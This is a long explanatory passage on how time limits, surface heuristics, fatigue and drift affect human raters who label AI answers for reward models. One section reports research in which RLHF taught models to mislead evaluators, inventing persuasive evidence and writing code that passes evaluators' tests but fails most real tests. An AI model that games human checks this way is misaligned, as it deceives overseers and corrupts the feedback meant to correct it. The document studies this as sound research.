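A developer training a reward model, however, can spread the quick labels over different pairs instead of holding a vote. Li and colleagues measure how much a choice reveals about the score gap by multiplying the square of the threshold by the variance of the choice. On the moderate pair, this measure is 1.68 for a careful label and 0.79 for a hasty one. Per minute of deciding, the hasty rater provides more information, 0.85 against 0.55. If both also spend four minutes reading, the careful rater provides more, 0.24 per minute against 0.16. When a company is already paying someone to read two long answers, it is therefore worth paying for a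 couple of extra minutes of thinking.

Sigurdsson and colleagues found something similar with video. Workers took about 14 seconds to watch a clip and just over one second to answer each question about it. The researchers compared asking one question per viewing with asking all 52 at once and repeating the process with several workers. Asking all 52 at once found 76.7% of the actions in 3.8 minutes of work per video, while asking one per viewing found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes. Individual workers missed more actions when they faced 52 questions, but other workers caught the ones they missed.

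This worked because the researchers counted an action as present if even one worker ticked it. If three workers each notice half of the actions independently, together they notice 87.5% of them (1 − 0.5³), while a majority vote would still catch only 50%. For preference labels, a company could ask several quick raters to list factual errors and have one careful rater check each one. That would make better use of quick raters than asking each for an overall verdict.

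All these calculations assume independent errors. Suppose instead that quick raters are right 90% of the time on two thirds of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining third, where the worse answer looks better at first glance. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three is now right only 72% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 67%, compared with 98% for 25 raters with independent errors. No number of quick labels can match the slow rater's 80% accuracy.

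Maddalena's results fit the less optimistic case. Twenty-five independent six-second labels should have cancelled out most random errors, but they agreed less with the experts than five 30-second labels did. Either the hurried workers shared some errors or they understood relevance differently from the experts.

### Choosing a limit for preference labels

Short time limits are easiest to justify when the rater can read both answers quickly and see everything that matters at once, as in a choice between two headlines or two versions of a greeting. A short limit also makes sense if the developer wants to know users' first impressions, although a reward model trained on those labels shouldn't be used to judge accuracy.

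Extra time per comparison is worth paying for when the better answer looks worse at first, as it can on technical subjects. Maddalena found the lowest agreement on two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and suggests that time limits suit general topics better. Extra time is also more worthwhile for long answers, because reading takes up more of the annotator's time.

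A company could combine the two by collecting three quick labels for each pair and paying for a slow one only when the three disagree. On the moderate pair, three independent hasty raters would all agree 41% of the time, and when they agreed, they would be right 95% of the time. But raters who rely on the same shortcut can agree on the wrong answer, and the slow raters would never see those pairs. The company could estimate how often this happens by also sending the slow raters a random sample of the unanimous pairs.

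## How raters judge long answers when time is short

A rater who reads 250 words a minute needs about four minutes to read two 500-word answers, before checking anything. Suppose each answer makes ten factual claims. This table shows how many of the 20 claims the rater could check under three time allowances, depending on how long each check takes.

| Time per claim | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Time needed to check all 20 |
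|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 | 20 | 20 | 14 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 | 11 | 20 | 24 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 3 | 8 | 64 minutes |

Looking up the year of a film may take half a minute, but checking a medication dose could take three minutes or more. The table also leaves out the time a rater needs to score the answers and write a reason. One rater of Google's Gemini said she had five minutes per task, which leaves almost no time for checking.

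Raters may need more than four minutes just to read a pair of texts and form a view. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median pair took 5.2 minutes, even though fiction contains few facts to look up. Individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7 minutes. To finish a pair in 1.8 minutes, the fastest participant would have had to read 500 words a minute without pausing to rate anything, so they probably skimmed some of the stories.

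Skimming is riskier when one answer contains a mistake. Suppose one of the 20 claims is false, the answers are otherwise equally good, and the one with the false claim looks more polished. A rater will pick the polished answer unless they find the mistake. If each check takes a minute and the rater checks claims in random order, the chance of a correct label is 5% with five minutes, 55% with 15 and 100% with 30. With less than 14 minutes, most raters get this pair wrong. A rater would do better by checking the doubtful-looking claims first, if the false one is among them.

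### Satisficing and surface heuristics

Raters who run out of time still have to submit a verdict, so they may settle for one that is good enough instead of working out the best one. This is called satisficing. A satisficing rater might read two answers containing 20 claims in total, check one suspicious date and assume the other claims are correct. This rater has worked honestly and could give a reason for the choice.

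The rater still needs some basis for judging the unchecked claims, and the look of an answer takes little time to inspect. Judging an answer by a visible feature such as length, layout or confident tone is called using a surface heuristic. This can be sensible. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a rater who knows nothing else should pick it. But all the raters who do so will be wrong about the same 40% of pairs.

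Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which faults raters notice. One group of online workers gave overall scores to 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by AI models. A second group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected scale) than about factual errors (0.64), which raters often can't find without a search.

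Hosking and colleagues planted some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The raters were paying attention, since they scored these answers below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters formed an early overall impression, which then influenced how they judged each type of error.

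### Length and layout

The largest public source of evidence on length is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model used for the site's rankings. The coefficient for length was 0.249, so a one-unit increase on the study's normalised length scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031, so a one-unit increase in any of them raises a 50% chance to less than 51%.

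When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so formatted answers seem to win mainly because they are also longer. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Those models are long out of date, but voters on a newer site favoured length at least as much. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that can search the web, and found a length coefficient of 0.334. The coefficient was only 0.141 on *SciArena* (2025), where researchers judge answers to scientific questions.

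Even that smaller figure may not reflect a preference for length itself. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, also accounting for citations and for how much each answer covered that the other did not. The researchers who rated the answers preferred those with more unique content, and length no longer had a reliable effect. In a second dataset, ResearchQA, a one-standard-deviation increase in relative length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 percentage points. But that dataset had only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models, so other differences between the models could explain the effect.

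*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers in training data were consistently but only modestly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not separate the two. A modest difference can still matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the labels.

There is less evidence on layout. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a simple preference model to 50 automatically discovered features of the answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. "Is structured with clear, distinct sections" had the second-highest positive weight, after educational content. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a model developed a significant bias towards a format when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data. If so, a few raters who reward bullet points could affect an assistant even when most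 other raters ignore formatting.

Site operators now make other adjustments too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emojis and emotional tone to the features Chatbot Arena adjusts for, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also corrects for how long answers take to load.

### Confident tone and fluent prose

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively or in other styles, and asked online raters to mark errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers for factual errors themselves.

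| Hidden instruction | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors in them. Raters were also worse at noticing when an assertive answer misrepresented the material in the prompt. Complex language had no such effect on how many factual errors they marked.

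The exact shares are uncertain, partly because the researchers' sample had about 60 answers per instruction and the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so raters had fewer claims to check. The study combined four raters' marks by taking the most common one, which hides errors that only one rater spotted. If each rater independently caught 30% of errors, the combined marks would catch about 22%. None of this easily explains why raters marked fewer errors in assertive answers when the researchers found more.

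Raters were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia but had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. All raters received the same piece rate and chose their own pace, so the study can't show whether a higher rate or more time would have helped them avoid being misled by the confident tone.

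Answers that seemed more assertive received higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may simply be because good answers sound more confident. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but the models also differed in other ways.

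The best evidence on how fluency affects ratings comes from *Style Over Substance*, in which Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers notice bad grammar without extra effort, but they can't spot a false date in a smooth sentence just from how it reads.

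### Citations

Raters can treat a citation as a substitute for checking the claim. Voters on Search Arena preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant citations had one of 0.273, so voters apparently gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones.

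Experts with access to the sources judged citations differently. *SciArena* reports that experts clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. In the analysis by Hou and colleagues, researchers favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations overall. In ResearchQA, each standard-deviation increase in mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

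This contrast probably has more to do with expertise and purpose than with time. A researcher who knows the literature can recognise an irrelevant paper from its title, while a member of the public has to open the page. The studies are also correlational, so they don't rule out that raters prefer answers with many citations for some other reason, such as a more thorough search.

### Answers that survive a quick check

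Raters' reliance on visible cues is a bigger problem if training teaches an assistant to produce those cues. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after this kind of training.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read in full. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

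The researchers trained the reading model twice, with two different reward models. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from untimed judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
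| Reading, from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple automatic tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would give the wrong verdict 50% of the time, so evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

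The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model learned to pass the checks that people tend to make. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. Giving raters more time may therefore not help much if they spend it on more of the same simple checks.

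The experiment can't show how much the time limits contributed, because the researchers never varied them. With 15 minutes to study the passage, evaluators might have rejected the same false arguments or found them just as persuasive. Labels made under an imposed time limit did not cause the problem. The reward model in the first row led to the largest rise in wrong verdicts, yet it learned from people who had been told in an earlier study to do their best, with no time limit.

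When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The evaluators judged single outputs as right or wrong rather than comparing two, and the models were small even for 2024. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to find.

### Whether haste causes the shortcuts

Most of these studies show that people use length as a shortcut, but they don't show that being rushed causes this. Chatbot Arena's voters have no employer and no task timer, and they still favour long answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that such voters may spend only about a minute on each comparison. If so, they choose to stop early, and longer time limits wouldn't change the habits of people who already do that.

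An experiment by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, supports the same conclusion. They paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge whether an AI model's answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. The model's explanations were 42 to 150 words long, so even the longest took less than 40 seconds to read. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong answers with short explanations, 54% of those with medium ones and 31% of those with long ones.

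The evidence for an advantage of medium length is weak. Only seven of the 15 answers were wrong, so each length group contained only a few of them, and some problems may have been harder than others. The overall failure rate is more informative. People with good hourly pay and very little to read still accepted many wrong answers, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation.

There seems to be no published experiment that gives raters different amounts of time to compare the same long AI answers. In studies of search relevance that varied the time allowed, rushed participants accepted more irrelevant documents as relevant, but they judged one document at a time, under limits of a minute or less.

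To test whether time pressure makes raters rely on length, a company could randomly assign them 5, 15 or 30 minutes per comparison, give them all the same pairs and estimate a separate length coefficient for each group. If it does, the coefficient should shrink as the time limit increases. If the coefficient stays the same, raters probably like longer answers or need more than extra time to judge them well. The company would also need to record how long raters spent, since some would finish in four minutes whatever the limit.

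Comparing existing sites is a poor substitute for an experiment that assigns raters different time limits. The length coefficient on SciArena is less than half that on Search Arena, but the two sites differ in their voters, questions and models, and neither assigned people to a time limit.

### When length and layout deserve credit

Readers often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. It may cover an exception or explain a step that the short one omits. LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment can't separate these benefits from a bias towards length. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Headings and lists can also help a hurried rater find the claim that needs checking.

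Raters seem to consider whether length is useful rather than always picking the longer answer. On Search Arena, the length coefficient for simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half the figure for all questions. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

A fair amount of text in AI answers is padding. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two of the paper's authors reviewed 500 answers and classified about 18% of the content as irrelevant and another 5% as conversational filler. The rest either answered the question or added related information, so a rater who rewards length is mostly rewarding relevant material, though not necessarily correct material.

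*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, counts a preference for length as a bias only when extra words lead the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. It tests for this with school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be any length. A company could test raters the same way by padding a wrong answer, shortening a right one and counting how often raters choose the wrong one. The test would be harder to apply to advice or creative writing, where the user may have wanted the extra material.

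### Checklists, split answers and AI help

The cheapest remedy is to have raters look for errors before they give an overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked marked errors more closely when the same person had just completed an error checklist. The checklist may have led raters to give errors more weight, or a first impression may have influenced both the checklist and the score. The checklist also doubled the cost per pair, and raters who used it still missed most of the factual errors.

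Wu and Aji had judges score accuracy and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the judgements made by AI models, especially on factual accuracy, but not those made by crowd workers. Asking raters for a separate accuracy score doesn't give them the time or knowledge to judge accuracy.

Hou and colleagues recommend written rubrics for judging citations, along with tools that show raters the relevant passage of a source. They haven't tested either, but the tools reduce the time needed to check each claim. If they cut a three-minute check to one minute, a rater with a 15-minute allowance could check 11 claims instead of three.

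A company could also split the two answers into separate claims and divide them among several raters. Suppose four raters each spend one minute reading the surrounding text and five minutes checking five of the 20 claims. Together they take 24 minutes, the same as one rater who reads and checks everything, but each task takes only six minutes and no one rater's first impression can influence all 20 checks. Someone still has to read both answers, decide how much each error matters and notice if one paragraph contradicts another, which adds at least four minutes.

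AI help could reduce the work, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective classification tasks worked no faster than people who didn't. Those with suggestions had to answer an extra question about the quality of each one, which may have used up any time saved. A tool that finds the right source could save more time on fact-checking, which these tasks didn't involve.

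Raters who get help from a model can also use another surface heuristic, which is to accept whatever it suggests. Participants in Friedman and colleagues' experiment often did this with wrong answers. AI judges may also be biased towards length, as three of the four that Hou and colleagues tested favoured longer answers in the data they examined. Wen and colleagues list other aids, including AI-written critiques and debates between models, but note that researchers have rarely tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

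Longer allowances are the most obvious remedy, and there seem to be no published results for long AI answers. A company that wants to try them could set the allowance for each pair instead of using one estimate for a whole project:

minutes allowed = total words / 250 + claims to check × minutes per claim

For the pair at the start of this section, with one minute per claim, the formula gives 24 minutes. At $20 an hour, that comparison costs $8, while a five-minute one costs $1.67. The company can lower the cost by having software mark the claims that appear in both answers so raters can skip them, since a shared mistake doesn't make either answer better than the other. If the answers share six claims, only eight of the 20 still need checking, so the time allowed falls to 12 minutes and the cost to $4.

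## Fatigue within a working session

Even with a generous time allowance, a rater may read the last comparison of the day less carefully than the first. At six minutes per comparison, a rater completes 60 in a six-hour shift. If each pair is a thousand words long, that amounts to about 60,000 words of reading a day, the length of a short novel.

Fatigue is a loss of capacity or willingness to make an effort, caused by work already done and reversed by rest. Boredom, practice and loss of motivation also change speed and accuracy over a session, but they call for different remedies.

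| Cause | Likely effect on labels | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Less care, at a slower or faster pace | Rest |
| Boredom | Less care, usually at a faster pace | A different task, even without rest |
| Practice | Faster and often more accurate labels | Little, since the skill outlasts the session |
| Loss of motivation | Less care, usually at a faster pace | A reason to care, such as a bonus |

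Raters can grow tired and bored during a session while also improving with practice. If practice raises accuracy by three percentage points over an afternoon and fatigue lowers it by three, accuracy stays flat, and the company may wrongly conclude that raters did not tire.

People notice rare signals less often the longer they watch for them, as when a radar operator starts to miss blips. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A preference rater looking for false claims has a similar task, and after checking a dozen true claims may check the thirteenth less thoroughly. But unlike a radar operator, who mostly waits and can't go back to a missed blip, a rater always has something new to read and can reread it. The decrement is therefore probably a better guide to how raters check facts than to how they compare two answers overall.

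### Signs of fatigue in the logs

A company can look for several signs of fatigue in the records of a session, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Possible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Faster submission | Practice, or shorter answers |
| Longer runs of the same label | Chance |
| Shorter written reasons | The rater has learned how much detail reviewers want |
| More ties or "slightly better" labels | Closer pairs |
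| More missed gold questions | Harder gold questions |

Runs of same-side choices are easy to misread because careful raters also produce them by chance. If a careful rater labels 60 pairs and the software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, the rater has about a 60% chance of picking the same side six or more times in a row at some point. A single run of six is therefore no evidence of carelessness, though a run of 15 would be.

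Missed gold questions are the most direct sign of fatigue, but a shift contains too few of them to show which raters are tired. If one comparison in ten is a gold question, a rater answers three in the first half of a 60-comparison shift and three in the second. A company could pool these answers to detect fatigue across a large workforce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, it would need roughly 430 gold answers from each half, or one shift from each of more than 140 raters.

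### Studies of raters over several hours

The best evidence comes from language testing. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring speaking responses* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters who scored recorded answers from the TOEFL iBT, an English-language test. The raters worked under four conditions that differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (scoring time without a break). They scored about 14,000 answers, of which 5,446 already had a "true" score.

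Raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. Those who worked a six-hour shift in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent. Accuracy was high overall, so the scores were still useful even when raters worked long hours. If the raters were split evenly, each condition had only 18, so a few unusually good raters could have affected how the conditions ranked.

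Raters on long shifts got less done, so a company that checks its logs only for suspiciously fast labels would miss this kind of fatigue. How fatigue affects pace may depend on the task and the pay. Recordings are hard to skim, so a tired listener may need to replay them or pause between answers. A tired preference rater can skip paragraphs, and one paid per label has a financial reason to do so. Long shifts could therefore damage preference labels more than scores for spoken answers, although nobody seems to have tested this.

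Some studies of rater fatigue have found no effect. *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020) attributes many of these null results to short tasks that required little thought. Comparing two long answers about tax law requires much more, so these results are weak evidence that fatigue doesn't affect labels for such comparisons.

In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, Henley and Piorkowski (2024) offer weaker evidence that fatigue starts much earlier. They conclude that people who label data begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but their experiment wasn't designed to test this. Ten employees of a technology company labelled individual messages from chatbot conversations for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25 minutes in a new tool, with half starting on each. The whole visit took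 about 75 minutes, including training, questionnaires and an interview, and participants had to think aloud as they worked, which is tiring in itself.

Henley and Piorkowski found that every participant completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first, whichever tool came second, and they interpret this as a learning effect. They report no measure of accuracy or fatigue over time. Participants may still have been getting tired, but the only trend in the data is toward faster labeling, so the study can't support a one-hour limit on sessions.

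*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* comes closest to measuring fatigue in preference labeling. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, and the researchers looked for fatigue by plotting the time each student spent per pair in the order the student did the work. They found a steady pace, which is mildly reassuring because the students received a flat $100 for the whole job, giving them as much reason to hurry as a piece rate would.

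But the students had seven days to finish. Judging by the median times, the job took the fastest student about two hours and the slowest about seven, so a student who spread it evenly would have worked about an hour a day at most. In a survey afterwards, four of the seven students reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their labels and two answered "maybe".

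Tired raters normally agree less with each other, but these labels could not have shown much of a drop in agreement, because any two students preferred the same story only 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers attribute the low agreement to differences in taste, and point out that the students' judgments of particular qualities of a story were consistent with their overall choices.

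### The parole judges

The most famous evidence on fatigue and judgement comes from courts. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on parole requests. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

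Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, and that tired judges take the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases had a significant effect. The researchers take this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passage of time does, though the two measures were closely correlated.

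The first objection was that the cases weren't heard in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, officials and a parole judge, and examined 227 further decisions. They found that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they accounted for lawyers, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they didn't report whether it remained as large.

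The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner converts the fall from 65% to 5% into a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. Estimates for mental depletion, the explanation that Danziger and colleagues favour, range from −0.10 to 0.25, and a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found 0.04. In a blog post, *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) argues that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect and that psychologists should dismiss the finding. His conclusion goes a little too far, since a long day in court may tire people more than a short laboratory exercise, but the size of the effect is a good reason to look for other causes.

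Glöckner found one by simulating a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake. This judge has a rough time limit for each session and doesn't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end favourably are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the others. Since 36% of all rulings are favourable, the favourable share of the cases that still fit is:

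(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The simulated judge leaves the longer cases until after the break, which raises the favourable share at the start of the next session. It therefore produces much the same pattern as the real judges, even though the simulation includes no fatigue. Danziger and colleagues also left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, and Glöckner shows that this exaggerates the decline.

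The simulation depends on the judge being able to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his basic simulation, the decline disappeared. It came back when he dropped the last 5% of cases and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

Two of the original researchers have since studied new data from the same parole boards. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, including those at the end of each session. The rate of favourable rulings fell from 60% to around 30%. After checking whether lawyers could explain the trend and testing several predictions of Glöckner's account, they concluded that neither was the main cause. They also say that officials set the order of cases at random, which contradicts what Weinshall-Margel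 and Shapard heard in their interviews.

The new decline is much smaller than the original one. By Glöckner's conversion, it is about 0.69, which is more plausible than 1.96 but still well above the laboratory estimates. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that hunger or mood could also explain the decline, and that a study of asylum judges found the opposite pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reviews the original study and the objections to it, and concludes that nobody should rely on the "hungry judge" effect in arguments about AI in law.

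Some decline within sessions now looks likely, but the parole studies alone are weak evidence about preference labels. They measure how often judges granted parole, not how often they decided correctly, so even a real trend doesn't show that later rulings were worse. Parole judges also have an obvious default, refusal, while raters comparing two answers have none unless the software supplies one, for example by preselecting a tie.

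Glöckner's objection applies to rating logs. A rater with ten minutes left before dinner may release a long comparison and take a short one. The last labels of the day would then be faster and have shorter reasons, which would look like fatigue but partly reflect which pairs the rater chose.

### Telling fatigue apart from the order of items

The simplest way to avoid confusing fatigue with differences between the pairs is to give each rater the pairs in a different random order. Every pair is then equally likely to come early or late, so the answers labeled late aren't harder or longer on average. This works only if raters label everything they receive. The company should record skipped pairs and fix the session length in advance, because otherwise the late labels cover only the pairs raters were willing to do.

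A related problem is that raters who leave early can hide the effect of fatigue. Suppose half the raters on a project are right 80% of the time and the other half 90%, for an average of 85%. If the less accurate half go home after two hours and fatigue lowers the others' accuracy by three percentage points, average accuracy rises to 87% even though everyone who stayed got worse. Comparing each rater's late labels with the same rater's early ones avoids this, but it still leaves out anyone who had already gone home.

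Repeating pairs helps to detect random carelessness. It isn't enough to show a pair in the morning, repeat it in the afternoon and count the changes, since some labels change even when the rater is rested. A better design repeats some pairs within the first hour and others within the last hour, with the same gap between showings. In the attentive-or-random model, if a rater always gives the same label when attentive, the chance that two labels match is:

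self-consistency = (1 + attention²) / 2

If attention drops from 90% in the first hour to 70% in the last, self-consistency drops from about 90% to 75%. Raters may remember a pair they saw 40 minutes ago, so when the company repeats a pair, it should swap the sides of the two answers and show many other pairs in between. Memory would still raise self-consistency somewhat, but it would do so in both hours.

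Self-consistency can't reveal a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, so the company could also compare how often each rater does this early and late in the session. If the pairs are in random order, the longer answer should be the better one just as often late as early, so a rise from 55% to 65% in how often raters choose it would suggest that they were relying more on length as they tired. The comparison needs many raters, since each labels only a few dozen pairs a day.

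A rater's previous label can also influence the current one, which makes neighbouring labels less independent than they look. Showing each rater the items in a separate random order keeps that influence from building up in the same direction at the same point in every rater's shift.

None of these comparisons distinguishes fatigue from boredom or loss of motivation. To separate these causes, a company could randomly assign raters halfway through a shift to rest for 15 minutes, switch to a different kind of rating for 15 minutes, hear about a bonus for accuracy, or carry on. If only resting improved later labels, fatigue would be the likely cause. If switching helped as much as resting, boredom would be more likely. If only the bonus helped, that would suggest loss of motivation. Practice would help all four groups about equally, so it wouldn't distort the comparison much.

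### Breaks, diversions and session caps

There seems to be no published trial of how breaks, short diversions or session caps affect the label quality of people who compare AI answers, or how long they stay on a project. The TOEFL study is the nearest substitute. It supports dividing a six-hour shift into two-hour sessions, but it doesn't show that two hours is the best length or how long the breaks should be.

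The parole data are a poor guide to the effect of breaks, even though favourable rulings jumped after each one. The judges chose when to stop, and they both ate and rested during breaks that averaged 38 minutes in the morning and 57 at lunch. Each of these could have contributed to the jump. Meier and colleagues suggest that mandatory breaks for judges might help, but they didn't test them.

Breaks may pay for themselves even if they improve attention only slightly. Suppose a rater works six hours at $20 an hour. Adding two paid 15-minute breaks raises the cost of the day's work from $120 to $130, or about 8%. If raters pick at random when they lose attention, the number of labels needed to detect a given preference is roughly proportional to 1 / attention². Raising average attention from 80% to just over 83% would then offset the extra cost. The case for breaks is stronger if tired raters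 use the same shortcut, because extra labels can't correct the errors they share.

Raters may skip breaks that cost them money. On a piece rate, someone who usually makes $20 an hour gives up $5 by resting for 15 minutes. In a shared queue, other raters may also take the remaining work during the break. A company that wants raters to rest would have to pay for the break and reserve their next comparisons. It would also have to stop the task timer, or raters who paused during a long comparison would lose some of their allotted time.

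Switching raters to a different kind of task for a few minutes costs less than a rest break because they can keep producing something useful. The switch should help more with boredom than with fatigue, and it might provide no rest if the new task also requires close reading. A company could, for instance, alternate comparisons with writing new prompts, though raters may need a few minutes to get used to the comparison guidelines again each time.

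Session caps are easy to enforce on one platform but don't limit how long a person works in total. If a platform cuts a rater's day from six hours to four, the rater loses $40 at $20 an hour and may spend the other two hours working for a competitor. A rater who does the competitor's work first would start tired, but the platform's records wouldn't include those earlier hours. A tight cap could also drive away experienced raters who depend on the income, and their replacements would need time to learn the guidelines. Limiting continuous work to two hours without capping the daily total would cost raters less.

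The story study gave raters more freedom by assigning each person a fixed set of comparisons and allowing a week to finish them. Raters could stop when they felt tired without losing the work to someone else. This suits people who notice their own fatigue, but some would leave everything until the last evening. A company might therefore combine the weekly deadline with a daily maximum.

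## Change in a rater's standards over weeks and months

Rater drift is a lasting change in a rater's standards or care over days, weeks or months. Unlike fatigue within a session, it doesn't go away after a night's sleep, so a well-rested rater can still judge answers differently in June than in March. Much of the research on rater drift comes from exam marking.

### Forms of drift

Exam researchers usually start with severity. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe a severe rater as one whose average score is lower than the work deserves. They also describe centrality, where a rater's scores cluster around the middle of the scale more than the work justifies. Over time, a rater can become more or less severe, cluster scores more or less around the middle, or simply become less accurate.

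Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, represents each rater's severity as a quantity that moves a little between sessions:

severity this session = severity last session + random change

The typical size of the change is estimated separately for each rater and is close to zero for a rater with stable standards. Uto cites studies that found both stable raters and raters whose severity changed gradually.

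Severity mostly cancels when raters compare two answers, because a stricter rater marks both of them down. Suppose a rater's impression of each answer is:

impression = quality + weight on length × length − severity

Subtracting one impression from the other removes severity but leaves the weight on length:

difference = quality gap + weight on length × length gap

If two equally good answers differ by one unit of length and a rater's weight on length rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance that the rater prefers the longer answer rises from 55% to 65% under the Bradley-Terry model. A change in the rater's weight on confident tone or caution would affect choices in the same way.

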